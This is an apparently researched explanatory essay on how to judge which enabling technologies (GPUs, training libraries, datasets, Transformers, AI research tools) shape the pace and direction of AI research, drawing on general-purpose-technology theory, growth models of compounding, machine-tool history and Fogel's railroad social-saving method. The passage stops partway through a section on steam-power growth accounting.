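# How to judge which enabling technologies most shape the direction of AI research

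## What an enabling technology is

An enabling technology is a tool or technique whose main effect is to make other tools, techniques or discoveries possible or cheaper. A familiar example in artificial intelligence (AI) is the graphics chip, or GPU. Engineers designed GPUs to draw the moving scenes of video games, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Training a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers, takes mostly that same arithmetic. AI researchers began using GPUs in the 2000s, and within about a decade they were the field's standard hardware.

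Cheap microchips gave rise to the video-game industry, which spurred the development of the graphics chips that other sectors now use for parallel processing (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018, *Deep learning, deep change?*). According to the same paper, research on neural networks goes back to the 1950s, but deep learning (the use of networks with many layers) became feasible only when researchers had both powerful graphics chips and large labelled datasets from the web. Graphics chips contributed none of the ideas in deep learning, and they would not have been enough without the data. This is normal for an enabling technology, and is one reason people find it so hard to agree on which technology deserves the credit for a field's progress.

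### Two concepts from economics

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea of a general-purpose technology in a paper that circulated from 1992 and was published in 1995. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, list the three properties that define such a technology, using their original names. General applicability means that many industries use the technology as an input. Technological dynamism means that its performance or cost improves quickly, helped by its users' growing spending. Innovational complementarity means that it raises the return to invention in the industries that use it.

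The theory relies mainly on innovational complementarity, in which makers and users of a technology give each other reasons to invest. A better chip makes it more worthwhile to write demanding software, which increases chip sales and helps the chipmaker fund the next improvement. But if users wait to see how the technology turns out, and the suppliers of skills and standards wait too, nobody invests. Klinger and colleagues consider this kind of coordination failure an ongoing risk.

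Electricity is one of the clearest examples of an enabling technology. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey describe how it changed the factory floor in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. Steam-powered factories ran their machines from a central drive shaft, so the machines that needed the most power had to stand near it. Once each machine had its own electric motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work. This, together with better machine tools, opened the way to Ford's assembly line. Electricity removed the constraint that had made the assembly line impractical, but engineers still had to devise it, and American factories took decades to make the change.

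A method of invention is a technique for producing new inventions, as opposed to a single invention. Economists trace the idea to Zvi Griliches's work on hybrid corn, seed that breeders obtain by crossing inbred lines. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, wanted to know why farmers in some parts of the United States took up the seed so much earlier and faster than farmers elsewhere. For each state and crop-reporting district he fitted a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

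$$P(t)=\frac{K}{1+e^{-(a+bt)}}$$

Here *P* is the share of corn land under hybrid seed in year *t*, *K* is the ceiling the share approaches, *b* sets how steeply the share rises, and *a* shifts the curve earlier or later. The curves for different areas then differ only in start date, slope and ceiling.

The breeding idea behind commercial hybrids goes back at least to 1918, but good hybrids reached different areas at widely different times because no one strain suited them all. Evenson and Kislev (2005) observe that the hybrid method did not itself yield a variety that a farmer could plant. It was a method of invention that breeders had to apply area by area, and each successful application was a new invention.

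A breeder who learns to hybridise gets a procedure for creating new strains, while a factory owner who buys electricity gets power and has to supply the ideas. A method of invention also doesn't need to be general. Hybridisation transformed corn breeding but had no effect on industries such as shipbuilding.

A technology can be both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention, and Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, argued that AI might be both. They separated robotics, which mostly automates existing work, from deep learning, which they thought could become a general-purpose method of invention and affect research more than the existing economy. Vannuccini and Prytkova agree in part, but they think AI is closer to a method of invention than to a general-purpose technology, because people use it to search directly for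 drugs, materials and protein structures, whereas a general-purpose technology only makes such searching more rewarding.

### The dispute over the general-purpose label

Scholars have applied the label to many different technologies. Vannuccini and Prytkova list uses of it for electric dynamos, control technologies, carbon nanotubes and 3D printing, among others. Writing about AI often combines it with other labels. For example, *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) describes AI as capital, labour, infrastructure, an emerging institution and a general-purpose technology all at once. Because the label is used so broadly, it is not much help in ranking technologies.

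In 2011, the economic historian Alexander Field went further and questioned whether economic history needs the concept at all. Bekar and colleagues quote his argument and answer it. Field pointed out that a single-purpose invention such as the cotton gin can have huge effects, while a felt-tipped pen has many uses and hardly matters. He doubted that steam, electricity and computing had similar enough histories to belong in one category. He also said theorists got the history wrong by treating the dynamo as the key to commercial electric power, when he thought the key was the steam turbine.

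The reply uses a stricter definition with six characteristics. The technology develops together with others that support it; it enables further technologies; some of those transform economic, social or political life; it has no close substitutes; it has a wide range of applications; and it starts out crude and grows more complex. Felt-tipped pens don't qualify because writers have plenty of alternatives. The cotton gin's importance doesn't count against the theory, which never implied that other inventions are unimportant. Bekar and colleagues concede that some accounts, including their own earlier one, overemphasized the dynamo, and say that the technology is the whole evolving body of knowledge about generating and distributing electricity. They also grant that the boundary is fuzzy, but economists find it useful to sort industries into monopolies and oligopolies despite similar borderline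 cases.

This is a decent answer to Field, but the criterion that rules out the pen, having no close substitutes, is the weakest of the six. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reject it because almost every general-purpose technology has had close substitutes. Their example is electricity, which competed with gas for the household market in the 1930s. Bekar and colleagues themselves offer a better test when they imagine taking electricity away and letting everyone switch to the next-best alternative. Mail and semaphore could substitute for the telephone, though badly, while nothing could substitute for the internet. This test replaces a yes-or-no criterion with the question of how much people would lose, which is more useful for AI too.

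Researchers also disagree about what the label predicts. Many economic models implied that a general-purpose technology would bring a burst of productivity growth as it spread. Ristuccia and Solomou's *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compared the use of electric power in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found that the gains varied widely, with no such general boost. Such results don't count against the definition used by Bekar and colleagues, which is based on the technologies' characteristics and leaves their effect on the economy open. They argue that lasers qualify despite having caused no upheaval, because lasers fitted easily into the existing economy. This defence works, but if the label implies nothing definite about growth, we learn little about how large AI's effects will be by showing that AI qualifies.

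Vannuccini and Prytkova argued in 2021 that AI was not a general-purpose technology, partly because so few firms used it. In their terms, AI had many uses but was not widely used. In 2019, AI jobs made up 2.4 per cent of American job postings in the sector where they were most common. In a Census Bureau survey covering 2017, fewer than 3 per cent of firms were using or even testing any given AI technique. Those figures are now out of date. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

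Their other argument, which has held up better, is that AI is a system of parts that different users push in different directions, rather than a single technology that spreads outward from a centre. Makers of self-driving cars want low-power chips and more accurate algorithms, while drug companies want medical data and algorithms whose results they can explain. Because the parts improve together, it is hard to say where a given improvement began.

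Klinger and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about deep learning three years earlier. In about 134,000 preprints in computer science and machine learning, they found the rapid growth, spread into new fields and impact in those fields expected of a general-purpose technology. The two findings are compatible because Klinger and colleagues studied research papers, while the other team studied firms and jobs. A technique can be widespread in research even if most businesses have never used it, and research papers are the relevant evidence for judging the direction of AI research.

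Another objection, made by Leusin, Jindra and Hain (2021) in *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, is that the traditional theory explains little about how general-purpose technologies emerge, because economists have found it hard to model them except as arriving from outside the system under study. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb similarly admit that economists can explain who will adopt a technology once it has been identified, but not when the next big one will come. Some later growth models improve on this by making the chance of a new general-purpose technology depend on the stock of applied knowledge. The objection still matters for AI, where researchers build many of their own tools. Graphics chips did come from outside, since AI researchers at first used whatever was made for the games market. Chipmakers now design for neural networks, so the success of the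 research influences the next chips.

### Pace and direction

Pace is how fast research advances, and direction is which problems and approaches it advances on. Suppose researchers in a field finish 100 projects a year, 20 of them on neural networks. A tool that halves the time needed for every project would let them finish 200 a year, 40 of them on neural networks. The pace would double, but the direction would stay the same because a fifth of the projects are still on neural networks. If a tool instead helped only with neural networks, and researchers switched to them to use it, the field might still finish 100 projects a year, but with 60 on neural networks. That would change the direction a great deal without changing the pace, at least by this crude count.

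For a laboratory that already trains neural networks, a new generation of graphics chips mainly changes the pace of research, because planned experiments can run sooner. The arrival of graphics chips in AI research also affected its direction. AI had long had two main approaches: a symbolic one, in which people write explicit rules, and a statistical one, in which a program, such as a neural network, infers regularities from data. Fast parallel arithmetic helped neural networks far more than hand-written rules. Cockburn and colleagues found strong evidence of a shift towards application-oriented research on learning from 2009 onwards. This is a change in direction, but the evidence does not identify its cause. Better chips, larger datasets and better algorithms arrived close together, so crediting any one of them requires a counterfactual, a judgement of what would have happened if it had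 been absent or late.

Cave and colleagues note that when one of several competing technologies wins, the uses it serves best prosper and the uses a losing technology would have served better suffer. Measuring pace alone would miss this effect on direction.

### The candidates in AI

Vannuccini and Prytkova divided AI into algorithms, computing power, data and the structure of the problem people apply it to. Their later version (2024) keeps only the first three. A finer division is more useful for judging what shapes AI research, because software tools, benchmarks and AI systems themselves may also shape it.

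Chips do the arithmetic. Researchers measure how much of it goes into a model as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. For most language models a good approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable internal numbers) and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²² operations. One chip that sustained 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need almost four years for this. A thousand such chips, if they worked together without loss, would need 33 hours.

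Training libraries, such as PyTorch, are software that lets a researcher describe a network in a few lines of code. The library uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how each parameter affects the error, and it runs the work on the chip. Bekar and colleagues would class calculus as a general-purpose principle, which people draw on to develop technologies. The library is a technology because it applies that principle for anyone who installs it.

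Datasets supply the examples a model learns from. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing methods. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, served as both. Researchers trained networks on one part of it and competed for the best score on another. Benchmarks also give researchers a target, which steers their work toward problems they can score.

A network's architecture is the pattern in which numbers flow through it. For language, the most important comparison is between the LSTM (long short-term memory), which dates from 1997, and the Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017 and which replaced it. An LSTM processes text one token at a time, carrying a memory forward. At each step, learned "gates" control how much of that memory to keep, what to add and what to pass on. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so a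 chip cannot process all the tokens of a passage at once.

In a Transformer, an operation called attention compares each token directly with the others in the passage and combines information from them, giving more weight to the ones that seem relevant. During training, the chip can do this for every position at once, using the large-scale parallel arithmetic that graphics chips do well. But long texts require a lot of computation, because in the standard design, doubling the length of the passage quadruples the number of comparisons.

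Training methods, which cover how a model learns rather than how it is structured, belong to the same layer. They include the initial training on a large body of text and the stage that follows, in which developers refine the model for particular tasks or let it use more computing power while it produces an answer. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability increasingly come from this later stage.

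The last candidate is the AI system as a research tool, which researchers use to write code, run experiments, search the literature or suggest what to try next. It is the closest candidate to Griliches's method of invention. It is also a product of all the other layers, and researchers can use it to improve each of them, much as engineers have long used computers to design computer chips. Progress could therefore compound, with each gain making later gains arrive faster.

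## When tools that make tools produce compounding growth

The classic case of compounding is machine tools, which are powered machines, such as lathes and milling machines, that cut metal into precise shapes. Factories use them to make parts for other machines, including better machine tools. In 1820 American firms had almost none. By 1930 the country's metalworking firms had about 1,050,000, according to a trade-journal survey cited in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States* (Thomson, 2010).

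### How toolmakers carried solutions between industries

Rosenberg's *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963) studied the firms that built machine tools. Guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars have little in common as products, but a factory making any of them has to turn, drill, mill and grind metal accurately. Rosenberg called this technological convergence. It let a toolmaker who had solved a problem for a gun factory sell much the same solution to a sewing-machine factory.

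Drop forging, which shapes hot metal by hammering it into a die, passed from arms factories to sewing-machine makers in the 1850s. Sewing-machine plants then made the earliest bicycles in both the United States and England. Toolmakers developed new turret lathes, which hold several cutting tools on a rotating head, to shape bicycle wheel hubs, and locomotive builders later used these lathes to make crankpins. Improvements also flowed back to the toolmakers. Carmakers demanded stronger and more automatic machines, and an engineer quoted by Rosenberg recalled that they also gave tool designers many proven mechanisms to borrow. Much earlier, Samuel Colt's factory had built the revolver's rotating action into the machines that made revolvers.

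Much of this knowledge travelled with people. Wright's *Can a Nation Learn?* (1999) gives the example of Henry Leland, who started as a loom builder's apprentice in 1863, moved to Colt's armory and then to a sewing-machine department, and later founded Cadillac. Bresnahan (2019) has since applied Rosenberg's ideas to computing, where technologists are the main customers in some markets.

These cases show that solutions spread, but not that invention kept speeding up. Thomson's patent counts are a better guide, and they show no sign of a growth rate that kept rising. American inventors took out 0.7 patents a year on metalworking lathes in 1836–46 and 91.5 a year in 1920–21. The annual number rose 35-fold by 1870–71 but less than fourfold over the next fifty years, when employment in the machinery industry grew about ninefold. Starting the comparison in 1880–81 narrows the gap, but patents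 still grew more slowly than the workforce. Patents are an imperfect measure, since early inventors left some important machines unpatented, including the milling machine and the turret lathe.

Toolmakers had a clearer effect on direction. Wright compares British cotton mills, which favoured a spinning machine called the mule, with American mills, which favoured the ring. The mule needed skilled operators and coped well with different kinds of cotton, while the ring needed less skill but strained the fibres more. Each machine suited local conditions at first, and then each country's choice reinforced itself. British mills trained more mule spinners, while specialised American machinery firms kept improving the ring, raising its speed from 5,500 revolutions a minute in the 1850s to 10,000 by 1880. By 1907–8, rings made up 82 per cent of American spindles and 16 per cent of British ones. Neither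 country had simply fallen behind, since their cotton industries were the two largest in the world and both were successful.

### Combining old technologies into new ones

The economist W. Brian Arthur has argued that all new technologies are combinations of existing ones, and that each can become a component of later ones. In 1912, for example, engineers combined the triode vacuum tube with existing circuit parts to make the amplifier. The amplifier enabled the oscillator, which generates a steady wave, and both helped enable the mixer, which shifts a signal's frequency. Radio transmitters and receivers followed, and then broadcasting.

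*The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) tested the idea in a simulation where the technologies were logic circuits. The program usually started with one component, a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. At each step it wired together up to 12 randomly chosen components and compared the result with a list of needs, such as adding two numbers or checking whether they were equal. The program kept the new circuit as a component for later steps if it came closer to meeting a need than any existing circuit, or did the same job at lower cost.

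Given a list of needs that favoured adders, the program found within 64,000 steps a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. Blind search would almost certainly have failed, because circuits with that many inputs and outputs can behave in more than 10^177,554 different ways. But when Arthur and Polak removed one intermediate goal from the list, the full adder (which adds two bits and a carry), the program did not find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps.

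The simulation also reproduced the uneven importance of real technologies. A few circuits became components of many others, while most had few uses. New circuits tended to arrive in clusters. For example, once the program had a circuit for OR, versions with three, four and five inputs soon followed. Luck also affected which circuits were widely used. In one run the program found "implies" before the simpler operation "not", and built it into dozens of other circuits. Its use fell later as simpler components appeared. Heavy use is therefore weak evidence that a technology was indispensable, because the technology may just have arrived first.

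The list of needs strongly affected which circuits the program built. With a broad list, it built a varied library, but some runs took more than 675,000 steps to reach a 4-bit adder. With a narrow list, it reached complicated adders quickly but built little else. When Arthur and Polak set random goals with no regular pattern, the usual intermediate steps often failed to help. So the result depends on problems breaking down into simpler problems of the same kind, and on somebody wanting the simpler ones solved.

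Each new component adds to the number of possible combinations, which suggests, but does not prove, that invention will speed up. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) reach roughly that conclusion in a model of the Industrial Revolution. In their model, people have combined and modified goods in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and a very long period of slow change is certain to end in a sudden takeoff.

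Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, also modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, but concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is our capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs, 100 make 4,950, and 1,000 make 499,500. A laboratory that can test 500 pairs a year would get through the pairs from ten ideas in about a month. With 1,000 ideas it would have almost a thousand years of work, and one more idea would not make it any faster. Weitzman's own example, retold in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, was Edison's search for a light-bulb filament, which involved trying thousands of materials. When testing limits progress in this way, a tool that speeds up testing is more useful than one that suggests more things to test.

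Another problem is that most combinations are useless. Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, recalls the economist George Akerlof asking whether most weren't "like chicken ice cream". Jones treats the value of each combination as a random draw and works out how good the best one will be. If values follow an exponential distribution, in which very good results are rare, the best value grows only with the logarithm of the number of combinations. Since *N* ingredients can make 2^*N* combinations, going from 10 ingredients to 20 raises the number of combinations from 1,024 to about a million, but the best one becomes only about twice as good.

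An explosion of combinations can therefore produce ordinary steady growth, even if researchers evaluate all of them. In this model, valuable ideas have to arrive in growing numbers just to keep growth steady, and Jones cites the sharp rise in patents and publications as support. This is another reason not to treat more patents or papers as proof that technology is improving faster.

### An equation for compounding

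These models differ over how much existing technology helps with the next improvement. A simple growth equation has one parameter for this:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,A^{\varphi}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, *c* is how much a fixed research effort adds per year when *A* is 1, and φ (phi) measures how strongly that level affects further progress. If φ is 0, the same effort adds the same amount every year. If φ is positive, each gain speeds up later gains, so growth compounds. If φ is negative, past discoveries make further ones harder overall.

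Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *c* · *A*^(φ−1), which falls as technology improves if φ is below 1, stays constant if φ equals 1, and rises if φ is above 1. People often use "compounding" to mean a rising growth rate, which requires φ above 1.

To see the difference, start with *A* = 1 and *c* = 0.1 a year. When φ is not 1, the solution is

$$A^{1-\varphi}=1+(1-\varphi)\,c\,t$$

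With φ = 0.5, this becomes √*A* = 1 + 0.05*t*, so technology takes 8.3 years to double the first time and 11.7 years the second. With φ = 1, the solution is *A* = e^(0.1*t*), and every doubling takes 6.9 years. With φ = 1.2, the first doubling takes 6.5 years and the second takes 5.6.

| φ | First doubling (years) | Second doubling (years) | Third doubling (years) | Level after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
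| 0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 16.6 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 20.1 |
| 1.2 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 97.7 |

In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. With φ = 1.2, the level becomes infinite at year 50, so the equation stops being usable some time before then, when something it leaves out runs short.

These cases are hard to tell apart early on. After five years the level is 1.56 with φ = 0.5, 1.65 with φ = 1 and 1.69 with φ = 1.2. Measurement error could easily hide differences that small, so we can't infer from a few years of fast progress whether growth rates will keep rising.

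A growing number of researchers can also make φ look like 1 when it is lower. Suppose that annual progress is also proportional to the number of researchers, and that this number grows by a constant percentage each year. For φ below 1, technology then settles into growth at the researchers' growth rate divided by 1 − φ. With φ = 0.5 and 4 per cent more researchers each year, technology improves by 8 per cent a year and doubles about every nine years. On a chart this looks the same as φ = 1, but growth would slow if the number of researchers stopped growing.

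The parameter also lumps together influences that people might want to change separately. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl use a more detailed equation, based on combinations of ideas, with separate parameters for how much existing knowledge each researcher can reach, how far earlier discoveries have used up the easy ones, and how easily researchers can form teams. For example, a better search tool might improve access to knowledge without making the remaining problems easier.

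### Harder ideas and slow inputs

The main evidence against φ of 1 or more comes from comparing progress with the effort behind it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. It looked at computer chips, seed yields, medical innovation and the economy as a whole, and concluded that keeping up the same rate of progress took more and more research. It was still the most debated paper at a gathering of progress researchers described in Not Boring's *What Do You Do With an Idea?*.

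A comparison like this can give a rough value for φ. Suppose chip performance doubles every two years for 20 years, a 1,024-fold improvement, and chipmakers must quadruple their research effort to sustain that rate. For the growth rate to stay constant, effort must rise in proportion to *A*^(1−φ). Four is 2² and 1,024 is 2¹⁰, so 1 − φ is 2/10 and φ is 0.8. These numbers are illustrative, but the calculation works for any technology whose performance and research effort can be reasonably measured.

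One objection is that progress within a single line of technology gets harder, but new lines offer easy gains again. Breeders, for example, may find it harder to raise yields with one method and then discover a better one. This is a reasonable objection to the chip and seed studies taken alone, but it is weaker against the economy-wide result, which should include the gains from new lines. A φ between 0 and 1 is still compatible with tools that greatly help research. It rules out only a growth rate that sustains itself without more research effort.

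A tool can also improve quickly and still do little for research, because the work depends on other things that improve slowly. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for computing and five for people to plan the work and interpret the results. Computers ten times as fast would cut the total to 5.5 weeks. Infinitely fast ones would cut it to five, so faster computing alone can at most double the project's speed. Rosenberg mentions a similar problem at the Cincinnati Milling Machine Company, where the cutters broke down before the machines driving them reached full power. More powerful machines were of little use until the company redesigned the cutters.

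Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found a similar gap in AI. Over several decades, the numbers of AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing resources doubled about every two. They relate the two with a standard production function:

$$Y=B\,K^{0.2}L^{0.8}$$

*Y* is research output, *K* is the stock of computing power, *L* is the number of researchers and *B* is a measure of productivity. With an exponent of 0.2, doubling computing power multiplies output by about 1.15. Five doublings, which take ten years, double output. A thousandfold increase in computing power would raise output only about fourfold. This limit is milder than the one in the ten-week project, because more computing power always helps a little, but output still grows much more slowly than computing power.

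Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponent from the accounts of American research and development firms, where pay makes up about 80 per cent of value added, rather than fitting it to the AI data. That makes the good fit more impressive, but it also means the exponent describes research firms in general. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that spent most of its money on chips would have a much higher exponent. The five-to-one explanation also counts only computing, but by their own formula, any growth in the number of researchers should have made output grow faster than computing alone would.

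They also assumed that AI's share of all computing was constant, though they give good reasons to doubt it. The revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of graphics chips, equalled 3 per cent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18 per cent in 2022, so AI's computing power probably grew faster in those years than they estimated. The growth of output also depends on how it is measured. The ten-year doubling describes the long-run volume of papers and patents, not how fast AI systems are improving. Their machine-learning benchmark measures doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, and patents have grown about as fast since 2012.

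The basic argument holds despite these problems. The research speedup from faster chips depends on how essential researchers remain, and the exponent of 0.8 on their number is an estimate of that. AI systems that can do researchers' work would make human researchers less essential, which is why the feedback loop from AI to AI research matters so much.

### How to check a claim of compounding

The first question is whether a tool helps people make its successor. Machine tools do, because a factory can use an accurate lathe to make parts for a better one. But a tool can be hugely important without compounding, as with hybrid corn, since high-yielding corn doesn't make anyone better at breeding, at least not directly.

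The next step is to list what else the successor needs. Chips help engineers design better chips, but manufacturers also need lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. Jones notes that the most advanced of these weigh 180 tons and use inputs from 5,000 suppliers. Faster design software helps with only part of the work of producing a new chip. If the parts of the work happen one after another, you can estimate what share of the total time the tool affects. A tool that affects half of that time can at most double the overall speed.

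Judging a tool's effect on the direction of research means running these checks separately for each competing approach. If the tool mainly helps one approach, and progress on that approach improves the tool, a small early lead can grow into a large one, as it did with ring spinning in the United States.

The last step is to compare gains with research effort over as long a period as possible, to see whether returns are falling. If effort stayed constant and each doubling took longer than the last, φ is below 1. If effort grew, doublings can stay regular even while returns fall. Chip performance doubled regularly for decades, which would imply φ = 1 if effort had been constant, but chipmakers needed more and more researchers to keep up that pace. With a fixed research staff, each doubling would have taken longer than the last.

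## Estimating what would have been lost without a technology

A tool can help people build its successor and still be easy to replace. If something nearly as good was available, or would soon have been, the field would have lost little without it. Estimating the loss requires describing a world without the technology in enough detail that other people can dispute the description.

The first step is to decide exactly what to imagine removing, because many arguments about a technology's importance come from people removing different things. Researchers were adding attention to translation systems in 2014, three years before the Transformer. Removing only the Transformer would leave those systems in place, so the loss would be smaller than if attention were removed too.

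The next step is to choose an outcome and a date. The cost of training a translation system of a given quality in 2018 would measure the pace of research, and the share of language researchers working on neural networks in 2020 would measure its direction.

Naming the next-best alternative is usually the hardest part, because it isn't always the thing the technology replaced. Without the Transformer, laboratories would have improved the LSTMs of 2016 or put the effort into something else. Once you have a believable alternative, you can estimate how much more the same work would have cost, or how much later the outcome would have arrived.

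### Fogel and the American railroads

The best-known estimate of this kind is in Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). Traditional historians regarded what-if questions as close to science fiction, according to Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn’t Change the World?*. Hardly any of them doubted that railroads were indispensable to American growth, and Fogel expected to confirm this, as the economic historian Lance Davis recalls in a review of the book.

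Fogel's measure, the social saving, is the extra amount that society would have had to pay to ship the same goods between the same places without railroads:

$$S=(P_{\text{alt}}-P_{\text{rail}})\times Q$$

*P*_alt is the cost of moving a ton of goods by the next-best alternative, *P*_rail is the cost by rail, and *Q* is the quantity the railroads carried.

Fogel worked this out in most detail for farm goods shipped from the Midwest to the East and South in 1890. For wheat, corn, beef and pork, he estimated the surplus at ten western markets and the shortfall in almost 200 other trading areas, and compared rail and water costs on a sample of 30 of the 825 possible routes. He added costs that the water rates didn't include, such as those from lost cargoes, extra wagon haulage, slow journeys and the months when canals froze.

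Local shipments were harder, because some farms existed only thanks to a nearby railroad. Moving their crops by wagon could have cost more than the crops were worth, so the owners would have abandoned the land. Fogel therefore made a second estimate from the value of the land that would have gone out of use. He also planned 37 new canals, 5,000 miles in all, and used detailed maps to check that engineers could have built them. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, and Davis between them give these results for 1890:

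| Freight | Next-best alternative | Social saving |
|---|---|---|
| Freight in general | Wagons only | Over a third of national income |
| Long-distance farm goods | Existing waterways | 0.6% of GNP |
| Local farm goods | Existing waterways and roads | 2.1–2.8% of GNP |
| Local farm goods | More canals and better roads | 1.0–1.2% of GNP |
| All freight | Mainly waterways | At most 4.7% of GNP |

The choice of alternative matters more than anything else in the table. Railroads look indispensable when compared with wagons alone, but only a useful improvement when the comparison includes waterways.

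People found this surprising partly because railroads were everywhere. Fogel pointed out that a railroad only slightly cheaper than a canal could have taken all the canal's traffic and still been of little value to society. The busiest lines were among the less valuable ones, and the most valuable were those that replaced wagons. Leunig cites Albert Fishlow's finding, for an earlier period, that the main trunk lines produced only 8 per cent of the total saving, since they tended to follow routes that already had good canals.

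Davis converts the loss into a delay, saying that without railroads Americans would not have reached the income per person of 1 January 1890 until 31 March. This looks too short for the whole effect. If income per person was growing by 2 per cent a year, three months of growth would be half a per cent, about the saving on long-distance farm goods alone. A loss of 4.7 per cent would have taken more than two years to make up.

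### Objections to the social saving

Fogel's social saving overstates the loss to shippers because it assumes they would have shipped just as much at the higher price, when they would have shipped less. For British passenger railways in 1912, Leunig (2006), in *Time is money*, estimated the social saving at 14 per cent of national income, but the gain to passengers at 6 per cent after allowing for journeys they would not have made without the railways. Fogel (1979), in *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy*, accepted that economists should estimate demand instead of assuming it fixed. The error didn't weaken his argument that railroads were not indispensable, because even the overestimate was small.

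Critics also argued that canals might have been more expensive to build than Fogel assumed. He replied that doubling the construction cost of his new canals would raise the saving on all farm goods only from 1.8 to 1.9 per cent of GNP.

The objection about spillovers is more serious. The economist Paul David argued in 1969 that cheap transport let other industries grow, and that if growth made those industries more efficient, the true benefit could be ten times the social saving, but he didn't name any industries. Fogel answered that the saving on farm goods was $214 million, or 6.9 per cent of farm output, so moving that much labour and capital into transport would have made farming only about 7 per cent smaller. Economies of scale would have had to be implausibly strong for this to matter much. The best case he could find was Bessemer steel, where the extra loss was at most $7 million,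 or 0.06 per cent of GNP.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, have since found a larger spillover that doesn't depend on economies of scale. They compared American counties whose access to markets improved by different amounts as the rail network spread. Manufacturers spent on average about 80 per cent of their revenue on materials, labour and capital, which suggests that another $80 of inputs would have produced about $100 of goods. When a railroad led factories to expand, society gained the difference. Fogel's method counts only the change in freight costs, so it misses this gain.

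Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that, with the population of 1890 unchanged, losing the railroads would have cut national productivity by 5.5 per cent, on top of a direct loss of 2.7 per cent that they take from Fogel. If they instead allow for a smaller population, because fewer immigrants would have come, the loss rises to 27 per cent. That figure reflects a smaller American economy rather than poorer individuals, since the calculation holds workers' welfare constant. They also find that Fogel's extra canals would have made up for little of the loss. These results rely on a model of the whole economy, with more assumptions than Fogel's arithmetic, but it is still true that a social saving is an upper limit only if the activities that the technology encourages are worth no more to society than they cost.

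Research probably fails to meet that condition more often than manufacturing does, because anyone who reads the results can use them, even though only one laboratory paid for the experiment.

### A worked example with graphics chips

Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million running a training workload on graphics chips, and the next-best machine would do the same work for $40 million. The social saving is $30 million. This is the most the chips could have saved the laboratory, because at four times the price it would have done less training.

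How much less depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity falls when the price rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is a constant ε, and the next-best machine costs *r* times as much, a formula in Leunig's survey gives the laboratory's true gain as a share of the social saving:

$$\frac{\text{gain}}{\text{social saving}}=\frac{r^{1-\varepsilon}-1}{(1-\varepsilon)(r-1)}$$

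When ε is exactly 1, the right-hand side becomes ln *r* / (*r* − 1). Here *r* is 4, which gives the following results:

| Elasticity | Share of the training still done without the chips | Spending without the chips | True gain from the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $40 million | $30 million |
| 0.5 | 50% | $20 million | $20 million |
| 1 | 25% | $10 million | $13.9 million |
| 2 | 6% | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |

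With an elasticity of 1, the laboratory would still have spent $10 million but bought only a quarter as much training. It would have dropped the least valuable runs first, and some of those were worth barely more than they cost on graphics chips, so the gain is less than half of $30 million.

All of these figures measure the value of training by what the laboratory would have paid for it, which leaves out what the results were worth to everyone else. That can be most of the value when nobody would have attempted the research without the technology. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton took less than a week to train the network that won that year's ImageNet competition, using two gaming cards that cost a few hundred dollars each. The saving on that run was trivial, but the result persuaded much of the field to take up neural networks. If the run had needed months on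 ordinary processors, they might never have tried it. Counting such missing projects requires other evidence, such as comparisons of researchers' work before and after Microsoft's Kinect made motion sensing cheap.

The total saving is also a poor measure of a technology's effect on the direction of research. Estimating that effect requires a separate price ratio for each competing approach. If neural networks would have cost four times as much without graphics chips, and programs of hand-written rules would have cost the same, the chips cut the cost of neural networks relative to rules by three quarters.

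### Steam and the timing of gains

Growth accounting instead estimates how much of the growth that took place came through the technology. It adds the contribution from extra equipment to the contribution from improvements in the technology itself. The first equals the growth of that equipment per worker multiplied by its share of national income. Between 1850 and 1870, for example, British steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 per cent a year, and the engines' share of income was 1.2 per cent, so extra engines contributed about 0.06 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Improvements that made steam power cheaper added another 0.06.

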